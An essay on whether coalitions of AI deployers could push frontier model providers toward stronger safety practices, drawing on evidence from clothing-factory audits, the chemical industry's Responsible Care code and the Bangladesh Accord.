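# Whether coalitions of AI buyers can raise the safety standards of AI suppliers

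## What a buyers' coalition is and when a supplier would obey it

A buyers' coalition is a group of organisations that buy the same kind of product and set common requirements for its suppliers. Clothing brands, supermarkets, oil companies and employers have formed such groups to raise standards in factories, food plants, tankers and hospitals. In artificial intelligence, the buyers would be deployers, organisations that use another company's AI model in their own work or products. The suppliers would be frontier model providers, the companies that develop and sell access to the most capable general-purpose models. Banks, hospitals and government departments, for example, could agree on safety requirements for those models and refuse to buy from providers that don't meet them.

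A buyers' coalition matters most for external harm, which is damage to people who are neither buyers nor suppliers. Customers who receive a faulty product complain or leave without a coalition, but buyers and suppliers have less reason to complain about damage to strangers. A supplier has a reason to change its conduct if the coalition's refusal to buy costs it enough money. Otherwise, the coalition's requirements may only give buyers and suppliers something to point to when critics ask about safety.

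A buyers' coalition differs from a voluntary code, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which suppliers adopt rules that no law requires and decide for themselves how strict those rules are. It also differs from a purchasing group, like those through which hospitals buy gloves and drugs, which brings customers together to get lower prices. Members of a purchasing group save money when it succeeds, whereas a safety requirement may raise buyers' costs. A law binds suppliers whoever their customers are, and governments can inspect, fine and prosecute. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) points out that firms that buy from other firms have no such authority. Their power over suppliers comes from how they behave as customers.

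### From a requirement to lost revenue

Suppose an insurance company pays a frontier model provider for access to a model that summarises claims. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider bills by volume. The insurer cannot see how the provider trained or tested the model. The insurer and thirty other firms write a shared requirement that they will buy only from providers that let an outside laboratory test each new model for dangerous abilities before release.

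Someone must check whether the provider complies, and here the laboratory does. This is third-party verification, because the laboratory is neither the supplier nor a buyer. One spring the laboratory reports that it received a new model two weeks after the public did. This is a breach, and each member of the coalition must decide whether to act. For the insurer, acting means moving its work to another provider, rewriting software, repeating its own tests and perhaps accepting worse summaries. The sanction, or penalty for breaking the rule, is the loss of the insurer's payments, minus whatever the original provider earns by selling the same computing capacity to someone else.

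The best evidence that members' reaction matters comes from the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Until mid-2016, when a factory failed Gap's labour audit, Gap expressed displeasure and helped it fix the problems. After that, Gap's sourcing department also warned failing factories that they could lose its business. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst 2020) uses records from over a thousand factories to compare those just below the pass mark with those just above it, which should otherwise be much alike. In the earlier period, a failing grade had almost no effect on later compliance. Once Gap added the threat, a failing grade raised compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. The comparison covers only factories near one retailer's pass mark, and it doesn't show how a supplier with many other customers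 waiting would respond.

### The compliance condition

Amengual and Distelhorst connect the case for penalties to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 work on crime implies that raising the cost to offenders reduces the number of offences. For a supplier the rule is that it complies when the profit it expects to lose by refusing exceeds the cost of complying. A simple formula gives the expected loss per year:

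Expected loss = S × m × (1 − r) × d × p × g

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Members' yearly spending with the supplier | $100 million |
| m | Share of that spending members can move elsewhere | 0.4 |
| r | Share of the freed capacity the supplier resells | 0.5 |
| d | Chance that a check detects a breach | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that members act on a detected breach | 0.5 |
| g | Supplier's profit margin on the lost sales | 0.4 |

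With these values, members can move $40 million of spending, and the supplier loses $20 million of that in revenue after resale. The chance that the coalition detects the breach and acts on it is one in four, so the expected loss is $5 million in revenue and $2 million in profit. A supplier that would have to spend $3 million a year on compliance does better to refuse. Because the terms are multiplied together, the threat disappears if any one of them is zero. Doubling the chance of detection from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected loss as much as doubling members' spending would, and may cost much less.

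A coalition would naturally announce S, but S overstates its power because few buyers can move all their spending. Amengual and colleagues studied a North American sportswear company, under the pseudonym Active, that had a strong reputation for attention to working conditions. They matched its factory audits from 2012 to 2015 with its purchase orders, worth about $196 million. Active dropped factories with poor records, but orders did not rise when a factory's standards improved, and if anything they tended to rise where standards got worse. One clothing factory went from thirteen violations to none by mid-2014 while its orders stayed about level. Bad factories were apparently no cheaper. Active's relationships with its suppliers were too inflexible for it to shift orders in response to audits, so both m and p were low even though Active seems to have meant well.

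The resale term r depends on the state of the market. A supplier with idle capacity loses the full value of a departing customer, while one with a waiting list can replace the customer and loses almost nothing. The margin g should count only the revenue from the lost sales minus the cost of serving them. The supplier's decision depends on its own estimates of d and p, and it has little reason to put p high if the coalition has never turned anyone away.

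A supplier deciding whether to comply also weighs rewards, because refusing means giving up any extra orders that buyers give to compliant suppliers. Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, followed over 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that reaching compliance with buyers' social standards was associated with an average 4% rise in yearly purchasing (uncertainty range 1% to 7%). Clothing accounted for most of the effect. Yet roughly 80% of the firms did not comply, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University study suggests compliance with labor standards benefits companies* (2018). Distelhorst told the newspaper that compliance pays but "it may not pay enough".

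The formula leaves out some consequences of a breach. A public breach can damage a supplier's reputation with staff, investors and customers outside the coalition, and it can bring regulation closer. Any of these may hurt the supplier more than losing the members' orders. The formula also counts only one year of lost orders, though customers may stay away for several. Finally, it treats every breach as a choice. Potoski and Prakash (2013) note in *Green Clubs* that some firms break the rules of voluntary programmes because they lack the knowledge or capacity to follow them. Helping such firms may improve their compliance more than threatening them.

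### Free-riding, adverse selection and cover

Free-riding means benefiting from a joint effort while leaving others to bear its cost. In the example, the insurer that switches provider bears the whole cost of switching, but everyone benefits from safer models, including competitors that never joined. *The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) describes this problem in consumer boycotts, and also a second problem, that each participant is too small for its own sacrifice to make a noticeable difference. Organisations are larger and fewer than consumers, which should help. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the result enough to bear more than their share of the cost. A coalition with a few very large buyers might hold together for this reason.

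Members are also more likely to stand by a requirement if they benefit from it themselves. Potoski and Prakash observe that mass markets for green products have mostly failed to appear, and that organic food is an exception because shoppers believe it is good for their own health. By the same logic, AI buyers should find it easier to stand by a requirement that protects their own data than one that protects strangers. A coalition can add the most by addressing harm to outsiders, but its members also have the most reason to free-ride on such requirements.

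Adverse selection is the tendency of a lenient scheme to attract firms with the worst records, because they gain most from its reputation. King and Lenox distinguish it from moral hazard, in which a firm adopts the outward form of a standard but doesn't make the effort it requires. Both can affect either side of a buyers' coalition. A provider with a poor safety record will join an approved list if entry requires only a signature. A deployer that uses AI carelessly may also join to look careful, especially if it spends too little with any provider for its membership to be tested.

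Cover is the use of a code to look responsible, or to hold off regulation, without changing conduct. King and Lenox compare an industry standard to a "smoke screen". Without a common standard, firms would respond to public pressure in somewhat different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences which firms were serious. A common standard makes firms look alike as long as outsiders cannot judge conduct for themselves, which is another reason to care about d. After an accident, a firm can also argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A deployer whose AI system injured someone could cite its coalition membership to make the same argument.

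### Codes that forestall regulation

Economists have a more specific account of cover. People who want a law must spend time and money to get it. If an industry makes a modest improvement first, the law would achieve less, and its supporters may decide that the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The industry pays for the improvement, which can be real, but avoids the cost of the law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the American chemical manufacturers' association used environmental improvements to discourage new regulation, while the chemical company DuPont used its own to encourage regulation that raised its rivals' costs.

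Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with over 2,800 American participants, using real company campaigns. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's action on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was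 already being solved, and this belief was associated with less support for a law. But they also expected less opposition from Walmart, which was associated with more support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of industry-wide action. They found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. The danger therefore looks small among the general public, but their studies did not cover the activists who campaign for laws or the officials who draft them. A buyers' coalition that enrolled every frontier model provider on easy terms would come closest to the conditions under which Malhotra and colleagues saw the largest effect.

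### Club theory

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski use the economics of clubs to try to explain why a firm would join a programme that costs it money, and when such programmes work. Economists call a golf course a club good because it can keep out people who have not paid and, up to a point, one member's game does not spoil another's. A voluntary programme's reputation is also a club good, because only members may use it and one member's use leaves as much for the rest. Members earn it chiefly by following the programme's rules.

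The name has value because customers and regulators cannot easily see which firms behave well. It keeps that value only if membership is a fairly reliable sign of good conduct, so members have to follow the rules. In their 2013 review, Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against members that shirk: outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. Strict rules make the name more valuable but attract fewer firms, and a programme that every firm joins cannot single out the good ones. Some sociologists doubt that sanctions are necessary. They argue that embarrassment before peers, shared values and the spread of good practice can hold members to a code, a view King and Lenox set out at length. The Gap results suggest that such means are not enough on their own, at least between a buyer and its suppliers.

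Club theory also shows where a buyers' coalition might improve on a suppliers' code. Potoski and Prakash warn that even when firms comply with a code, the customers and investors who were supposed to reward them may not do so. A coalition consists of customers who have promised the reward, or the penalty, in advance. But members can break that promise as easily as suppliers can break theirs, so enforcement would have to cover buyers who keep buying from a provider in breach.

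### What would count as success

A coalition succeeds if suppliers act differently than they would have without it. High compliance doesn't establish this, because a provider that had already planned to let an outside laboratory test its models can sign the insurers' requirement and meet it in full without changing anything. Approved suppliers may also behave better than others because careful firms are the ones that join. Potoski and Prakash treat the change in conduct as the more demanding test and admit that it is hard to apply, because something researchers cannot observe may lead a firm both to join and to improve. Comparisons like the one around Gap's pass mark, or random assignment where it is possible, give better evidence of whether the coalition changed suppliers' conduct.

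The size of the effect depends on how many suppliers change and how much each one changes. A strict scheme that two suppliers follow may achieve less than a mild one that fifty follow. An AI provider could also sell a carefully tested version of its model to coalition members and an untested one to everybody else. The members would get what they asked for, but the untested version would still put outsiders at risk.

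## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code with no penalties

Responsible Care is a code that American chemical manufacturers adopted for themselves, not a buyers' coalition, but it is relevant here as one of the best-measured voluntary codes. The US government publishes the toxic emissions of large chemical plants whether or not their owners take part, so researchers can compare members with non-members. In the first decade, members faced almost no penalty for ignoring the code, so its record shows what a code achieves without sanctions.

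### Bhopal and what members promised

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole industry. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public did not distinguish between companies, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, so a careful firm could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

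The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes. Together these listed over 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely, dealing with neighbours and overseeing distributors and customers. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

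Every year each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a hired consultant saw how individual firms were doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee, which urged them to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on some parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

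The association had reasons to be lenient. Competition law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. A trade association also depends on its members' dues, and a firm that disliked the code could leave and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested whether embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice could replace penalties. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register to which plants report their emissions. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

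King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so comparing total emissions would have been misleading. King and Lenox instead estimated how much each plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

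Large, well-known firms and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join. So were firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch of the industry, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant in a straightforward comparison of the two groups. King and Lenox then controlled for fixed differences between firms, in effect looking at what changed when a firm joined or left. Members still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this second test had little data to draw on.

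A comparison with the years before the programme gives stronger evidence. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Measured plant by plant, members' rate rose by more than 2 points, but still by less than non-members' rate. These gaps remained significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms or plants. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report large cuts and still fall behind the rest of the industry.

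King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism but mention other explanations. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members and so pushed them to clean up, in which case the comparison understates its benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The evidence that members did not improve faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly.

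Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that sign up are those that find it hard to cut pollution, the code will look less effective than it is. They needed an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself affect pollution at the plant being studied. For firms with several plants, they used conditions at the other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of what the code requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. For firms with a single plant, they used factors such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

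In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members polluted no less per employee than equivalent non-members. The uncertainty range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

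The method assumes that cleaning up the New Jersey plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the one in Louisiana. A firm that learns a technique at one plant could well use it at another, although statistical checks gave no sign that this had distorted the results. The size of the estimate also changed a good deal between versions, so the 15.9% figure is not precise. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution, and neither did King and Lenox, who used a different method.

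### Accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had about 1.6 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants, but members also tended to run larger and more hazardous plants. After correcting for this and for firms' choice to join, the economists estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%.

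Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives the estimates behind this figure. The second row covers accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure, or breaches of safety rules related to the code.

| Yearly accidents per 100 member plants | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
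| Process accidents and those related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

The first two differences are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the data contain just 304 accidents. The estimates without the programme are also inconsistent, because process and code-related accidents are a subset of all serious accidents but are estimated to be more frequent than the total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, which matches members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They calculate that even this would save about $180 million a year. The code probably did reduce accidents, but perhaps by much less than 69%.

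Both results could hold, because safety and pollution affect a company's profits differently. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by attending to safety, and the code made them do so. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety. Workers also have good reason to cooperate. But cutting emissions often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the register. The company would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to people outside it. On this account, a code without penalties can help firms take steps that are already profitable, but it does little to reduce harm to outsiders.

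The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that accidents at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. Investors may have believed, partly correctly, that members had become safer. But the industry gained this protection while members were cutting their pollution no faster than other firms, which is what one would expect if the code served partly to shield members from scrutiny.

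### Expulsion and who joins

If dirty firms joined because membership required little of them, a credible threat of expulsion should keep some of them out. Lenox and Nash (2003) examined this by comparing four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, while the less successful ones had none.

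Four programmes are too few to establish a link between willingness to expel members and who joins, and Lenox presents the link as speculation. The programmes also came from different industries and differed in other ways. Because the study concerns who joins, it doesn't establish that expulsion makes members cleaner after they join.

The association of chemical distributors, the firms that store and deliver manufacturers' products, went furthest in using the threat of expulsion. It launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first reporting deadline, all of which later met the requirement and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. After making on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Nash notes that the association never published the names,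 so customers could not easily learn which distributors had refused.

### Outside certification and government inspectors

The chemical manufacturers eventually accepted outside checks as well. From 1994 a member could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review its management. The team checked, for instance, whether the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and could keep it private. About half the members had gone through such a review by mid-2000.

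Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, says the industry resisted its findings at first and then responded constructively. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the association introduced third-party verification and a system for disciplining noncompliant firms. He also cites later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory for every member, so it can't show what compulsory certification achieved.

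Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant reduction in the frequency or severity of accidents at member facilities after 2005, relative to the others. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Members may also have made the easier safety improvements before certification, or doubted that anyone would act on the auditors' findings.

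In the trade press, 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits the programme with making the association's members three times safer than other chemical companies. This simple comparison is no better a guide to the code's effect than the accident counts of the 1990s, which made members look more dangerous.

Government inspectors may matter more than private auditors. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had poor compliance records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

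Gap's threats to failing factories improved their compliance. This doesn't contradict the last result, because Gap tied its threats to how factories did in audits. A company that can escape a threat by making a promise has a reason to promise, but much less reason to do anything afterwards.

The American nuclear industry combined a private code with a powerful regulator. Its safety institute inspected power stations and twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. They suspect the institute worked because the regulator backed it, though the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

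### What carries over to buyers

The distributors were stricter than the manufacturers largely because of pressure from their trading partners. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and contracts gave manufacturers the right to audit them. A distributor with many suppliers faced a different audit from each, so a single strict audit saved trouble. In 1995, researchers interviewed 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care and found that the firms varied greatly in what they had changed inside their own plants. But all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

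Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they do business with. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for inspections of how distributors unloaded hazardous chemicals, because the standard audit checked only that a procedure existed. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to obtain certification to an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. These cases are encouraging for a buyers' coalition, but Nash had no data on whether distributors or car-parts makers became cleaner or safer as a result.

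A coalition of AI buyers would not collect dues from the providers it was supposed to discipline, so it could reject one without losing income. But it would depend on its own members, and might be just as reluctant to expel a large bank that kept buying from a provider in breach. It could also repeat the manufacturers' mistake of requiring procedures without saying what they should achieve. A provider could then meet a requirement to "assess" dangerous abilities by writing a document, without changing the model.

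The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests that buyers would need penalties most for harm to third parties, which resembles the emissions that Responsible Care members failed to cut faster than non-members. A shared code with regular reporting might be enough for failures that already drive away a provider's customers. The coalition would also need comparable records from providers that refused to join, since researchers discovered the chemical code's weakness only because non-members had to report their emissions too.

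## The Bangladesh Accord: a binding contract among clothing brands

The Bangladesh Accord was a contract that clothing brands signed with trade unions in 2013 to make their suppliers' factories safer. Its members were buyers, so it is a closer precedent for a coalition of AI buyers than Responsible Care. It also included a way to hold members to their promises, a problem that the chemical manufacturers left open. If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take the brand to arbitration and enforce the decision in court.

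### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building near Bangladesh's capital, Dhaka, housed five clothing factories. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) notes that its permit was for commercial use and that illegal alterations had made room for more industrial units. The building collapsed on 24 April 2013. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau) reports that the collapse killed 1,134 workers and injured thousands.

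Private auditors had inspected factories in Rana Plaza before it collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, an audit by the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland missed the building's defects and even praised its "good construction quality". That audit took place only a few months before the collapse, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*. Another company, Bureau Veritas, overlooked obvious building violations when it audited a different factory there. In 2016, survivors and human rights groups complained to the German authorities about the TÜV Rheinland audit. Human Rights Watch (2018) treated the authorities' report, published in 2018, as evidence that such audits have serious problems.

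Part of the explanation is that audits of working conditions seldom covered a building's structure before Rana Plaza, as the University of Aberdeen's *Social audits and modern slavery* points out. Auditors paid by suppliers also have a reason to overlook faults. But even when audits found faults, buyers did not always act on them. Walmart's audit of Tazreen, another Bangladeshi factory, recorded violations of the retailer's code, and Walmart kept buying from the factory until it burned. In terms of the compliance condition, the chance of detecting a breach (d) was too low at Rana Plaza, while the problem at Tazreen was the chance that a buyer acts on what it knows (p).

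### The terms of the contract

Forty brands initially signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), along with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. The contract committed the brands to a five-year programme covering all the factories in Bangladesh that made their products. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records that the number of brands had risen to 220 by July 2015.

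How much a factory had to do depended on its importance to the brand. The most important factories, which together made at least about 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output, had to accept safety inspections, repairs and fire-safety training. Other major or long-term suppliers had to accept inspections and repairs. Together, these two groups had to make up about 65% of the brand's output in Bangladesh. Factories with occasional or small orders received a limited inspection, and had to make repairs too if it revealed a high risk.

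A steering committee ran the programme. The brands and the unions each chose up to three members, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee could decide by majority vote, so the brands could not outvote the unions on their own.

The committee appointed a safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factories therefore did not choose or pay the people who inspected them.

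Within two weeks of a visit, the inspector had to send a report to the factory's managers, its worker representatives and the brands. The report and any repair plan had to be made public within six weeks. The inspector could also publicly name factories that were slow to make repairs. The Accord published a list of all its suppliers, including subcontractors, but kept confidential which brand used which factory, so outsiders could learn that a factory was dangerous but not which brands bought from it.

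Brands had to require factories to make repairs by fixed deadlines and to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed the building. They also had to make factories respect workers' right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. The owner of a factory in Rana Plaza had forced employees to work despite the danger, according to the University of Aberdeen.

If a factory refused to take part, each signatory buying from it had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying. Every other signatory had the same duty, so the factory could not replace one signatory's orders with another's. This lowered r, the share of freed capacity that a supplier can resell, and each large brand that joined lowered it further.

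The contract also placed duties on brands as customers. They had to negotiate commercial terms that made repairs financially possible for their main suppliers, which they could do through loans, joint investments or direct payment. For the first two years, they also had to keep their orders from these suppliers at or above the previous year's level, as long as the business remained commercially viable and the factory met their requirements. Continued orders would matter a good deal to a factory owner deciding whether to borrow money for a new staircase. However, the contract specified no price or sum of money, and the "commercially viable" condition gave brands some room to stop ordering from a supplier.

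Disputes went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide them. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which private arbitrators take the place of a judge. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

The unions' signature matters because brands would tend to leave enforcement to one another rather than take a competitor to arbitration. The unions represented the people an unsafe building would kill, and AI buyers would need to find a party with a similar interest in enforcing the buyers' commitments.

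### Two brands in arbitration

The unions used the clause twice, beginning proceedings against one global fashion brand in July 2016 and another in October 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the cases were about whether the brands had required their suppliers to meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms that made the repairs affordable.

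The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal of three arbitrators, which the court administered in The Hague, was not formed until February 2017. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it had jurisdiction and that the claims could go ahead, but it kept the brands' names confidential. Both brands settled before a hearing planned for March 2018, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had met the terms of their settlements.

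In the January settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. It also agreed to pay $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. IndustriALL called the settlement one of the largest payments a brand had ever made to fix dangers in its supply chain. The terms of the December settlement remain secret, but LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports the unions' estimate that the two settlements together would ensure repairs at over 200 factories.

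These cases showed that the contract could bind brands in practice, since two large companies paid money they had evidently not planned to pay. But the brands were never publicly named, so they avoided any loss of reputation. Because both cases settled, no tribunal decided how much a brand must contribute before repairs count as financially feasible. Only two of some 220 signatories faced such cases, perhaps because the others mostly complied, or because the unions could afford to pursue only the worst.

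### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord, which Boudreau attributes to the unions' participation and the arbitration clause. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap, together accounted for most North American clothing imports from Bangladesh. Like the Accord, the Alliance planned to run for five years, and the two programmes coordinated their work.

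| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Contract between brands and unions, with arbitration enforceable in court | Agreement among companies, with fewer binding commitments |
| Reach | Over 2 million workers by May 2018 | 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers |
| Factories that refuse | Each brand buying from them must warn them, then stop | All members suspend them |
| Cost of repairs | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | Weaker commitments to finance repairs |

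By Boudreau's count, the Alliance suspended 179 factories, which could then not sell to any of its 29 members. In contrast, the chemical manufacturers' association, which relied on its members' dues, said it had never expelled a member.

The Alliance's final report claimed that factories had corrected 93% of the faults its inspectors found. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* adds that 428 factories had finished every major item in their original repair plans and that nearly 1.6 million workers had received fire-safety training. These figures come from the Alliance itself. If the 93% excludes suspended factories, it is partly the result of dropping those that had made the least progress. The International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* cites critics who complained that an earlier report lacked transparency and specifics.

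Factories outside both programmes came under a government scheme, which offers a rough comparison. Devex reports that by February 2018 only 14% of the scheme's 754 factories had fixed more than half of their problems, and only 21 factories, or 3%, had fixed all of them. The gap is too large to dismiss, but unlike the Alliance's factories, these had no large Western customers insisting on repairs, and they probably had less money to pay for them.

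The Accord and the Alliance operated in Bangladesh in the same years, but it is hard to tell from comparing them whether the Accord's stricter legal form made its factories safer. Brands chose which programme to join, and European and American brands may have used different kinds of factories. The Alliance's record shows that buyers can cut off many suppliers without giving unions the power to take the buyers to arbitration. The arbitration clause did more to discipline the brands themselves, especially over who would pay.

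### A randomised trial of safety committees

Boudreau's study gives the best evidence on what a coalition's enforcement can change, because the factories that received it were chosen at random. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law had required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committees had to meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. The government barely enforced the rule. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its suppliers. It introduced its programmes in stages anyway, so it let Boudreau choose at random which factories went first.

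The trial ran during 2017 and 2018 in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In the 41 treatment factories, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, approved an action plan and checked for six months that the committee was carrying it out. It warned factories that repeatedly failing to send evidence would move them towards suspension. The 43 control factories went through the programme after the study ended. Both groups already faced suspension if they didn't repair their buildings, so the trial measures only the effect of adding the training, monitoring and warnings.

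Researchers visited each factory before the programme, about five months later, and again at nine or ten months. By the second visit, 56% of committees in the treatment group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the control group. Overall compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher. An index of safety measures, which included a check of the factory floor and workers' knowledge of safety, improved by about 0.15 standard deviations. For example, workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and use machines with proper guards.

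The effect on injuries is harder to measure because a committee that works well may encourage workers to report more of them. In the 62 factories with usable records, visits to the factory clinic fell by 15 to 16%, though the estimate was imprecise. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because of minor ones, but the increase could have been due to chance. Boudreau takes the two results together as a sign that workers became safer and reported more of their injuries.

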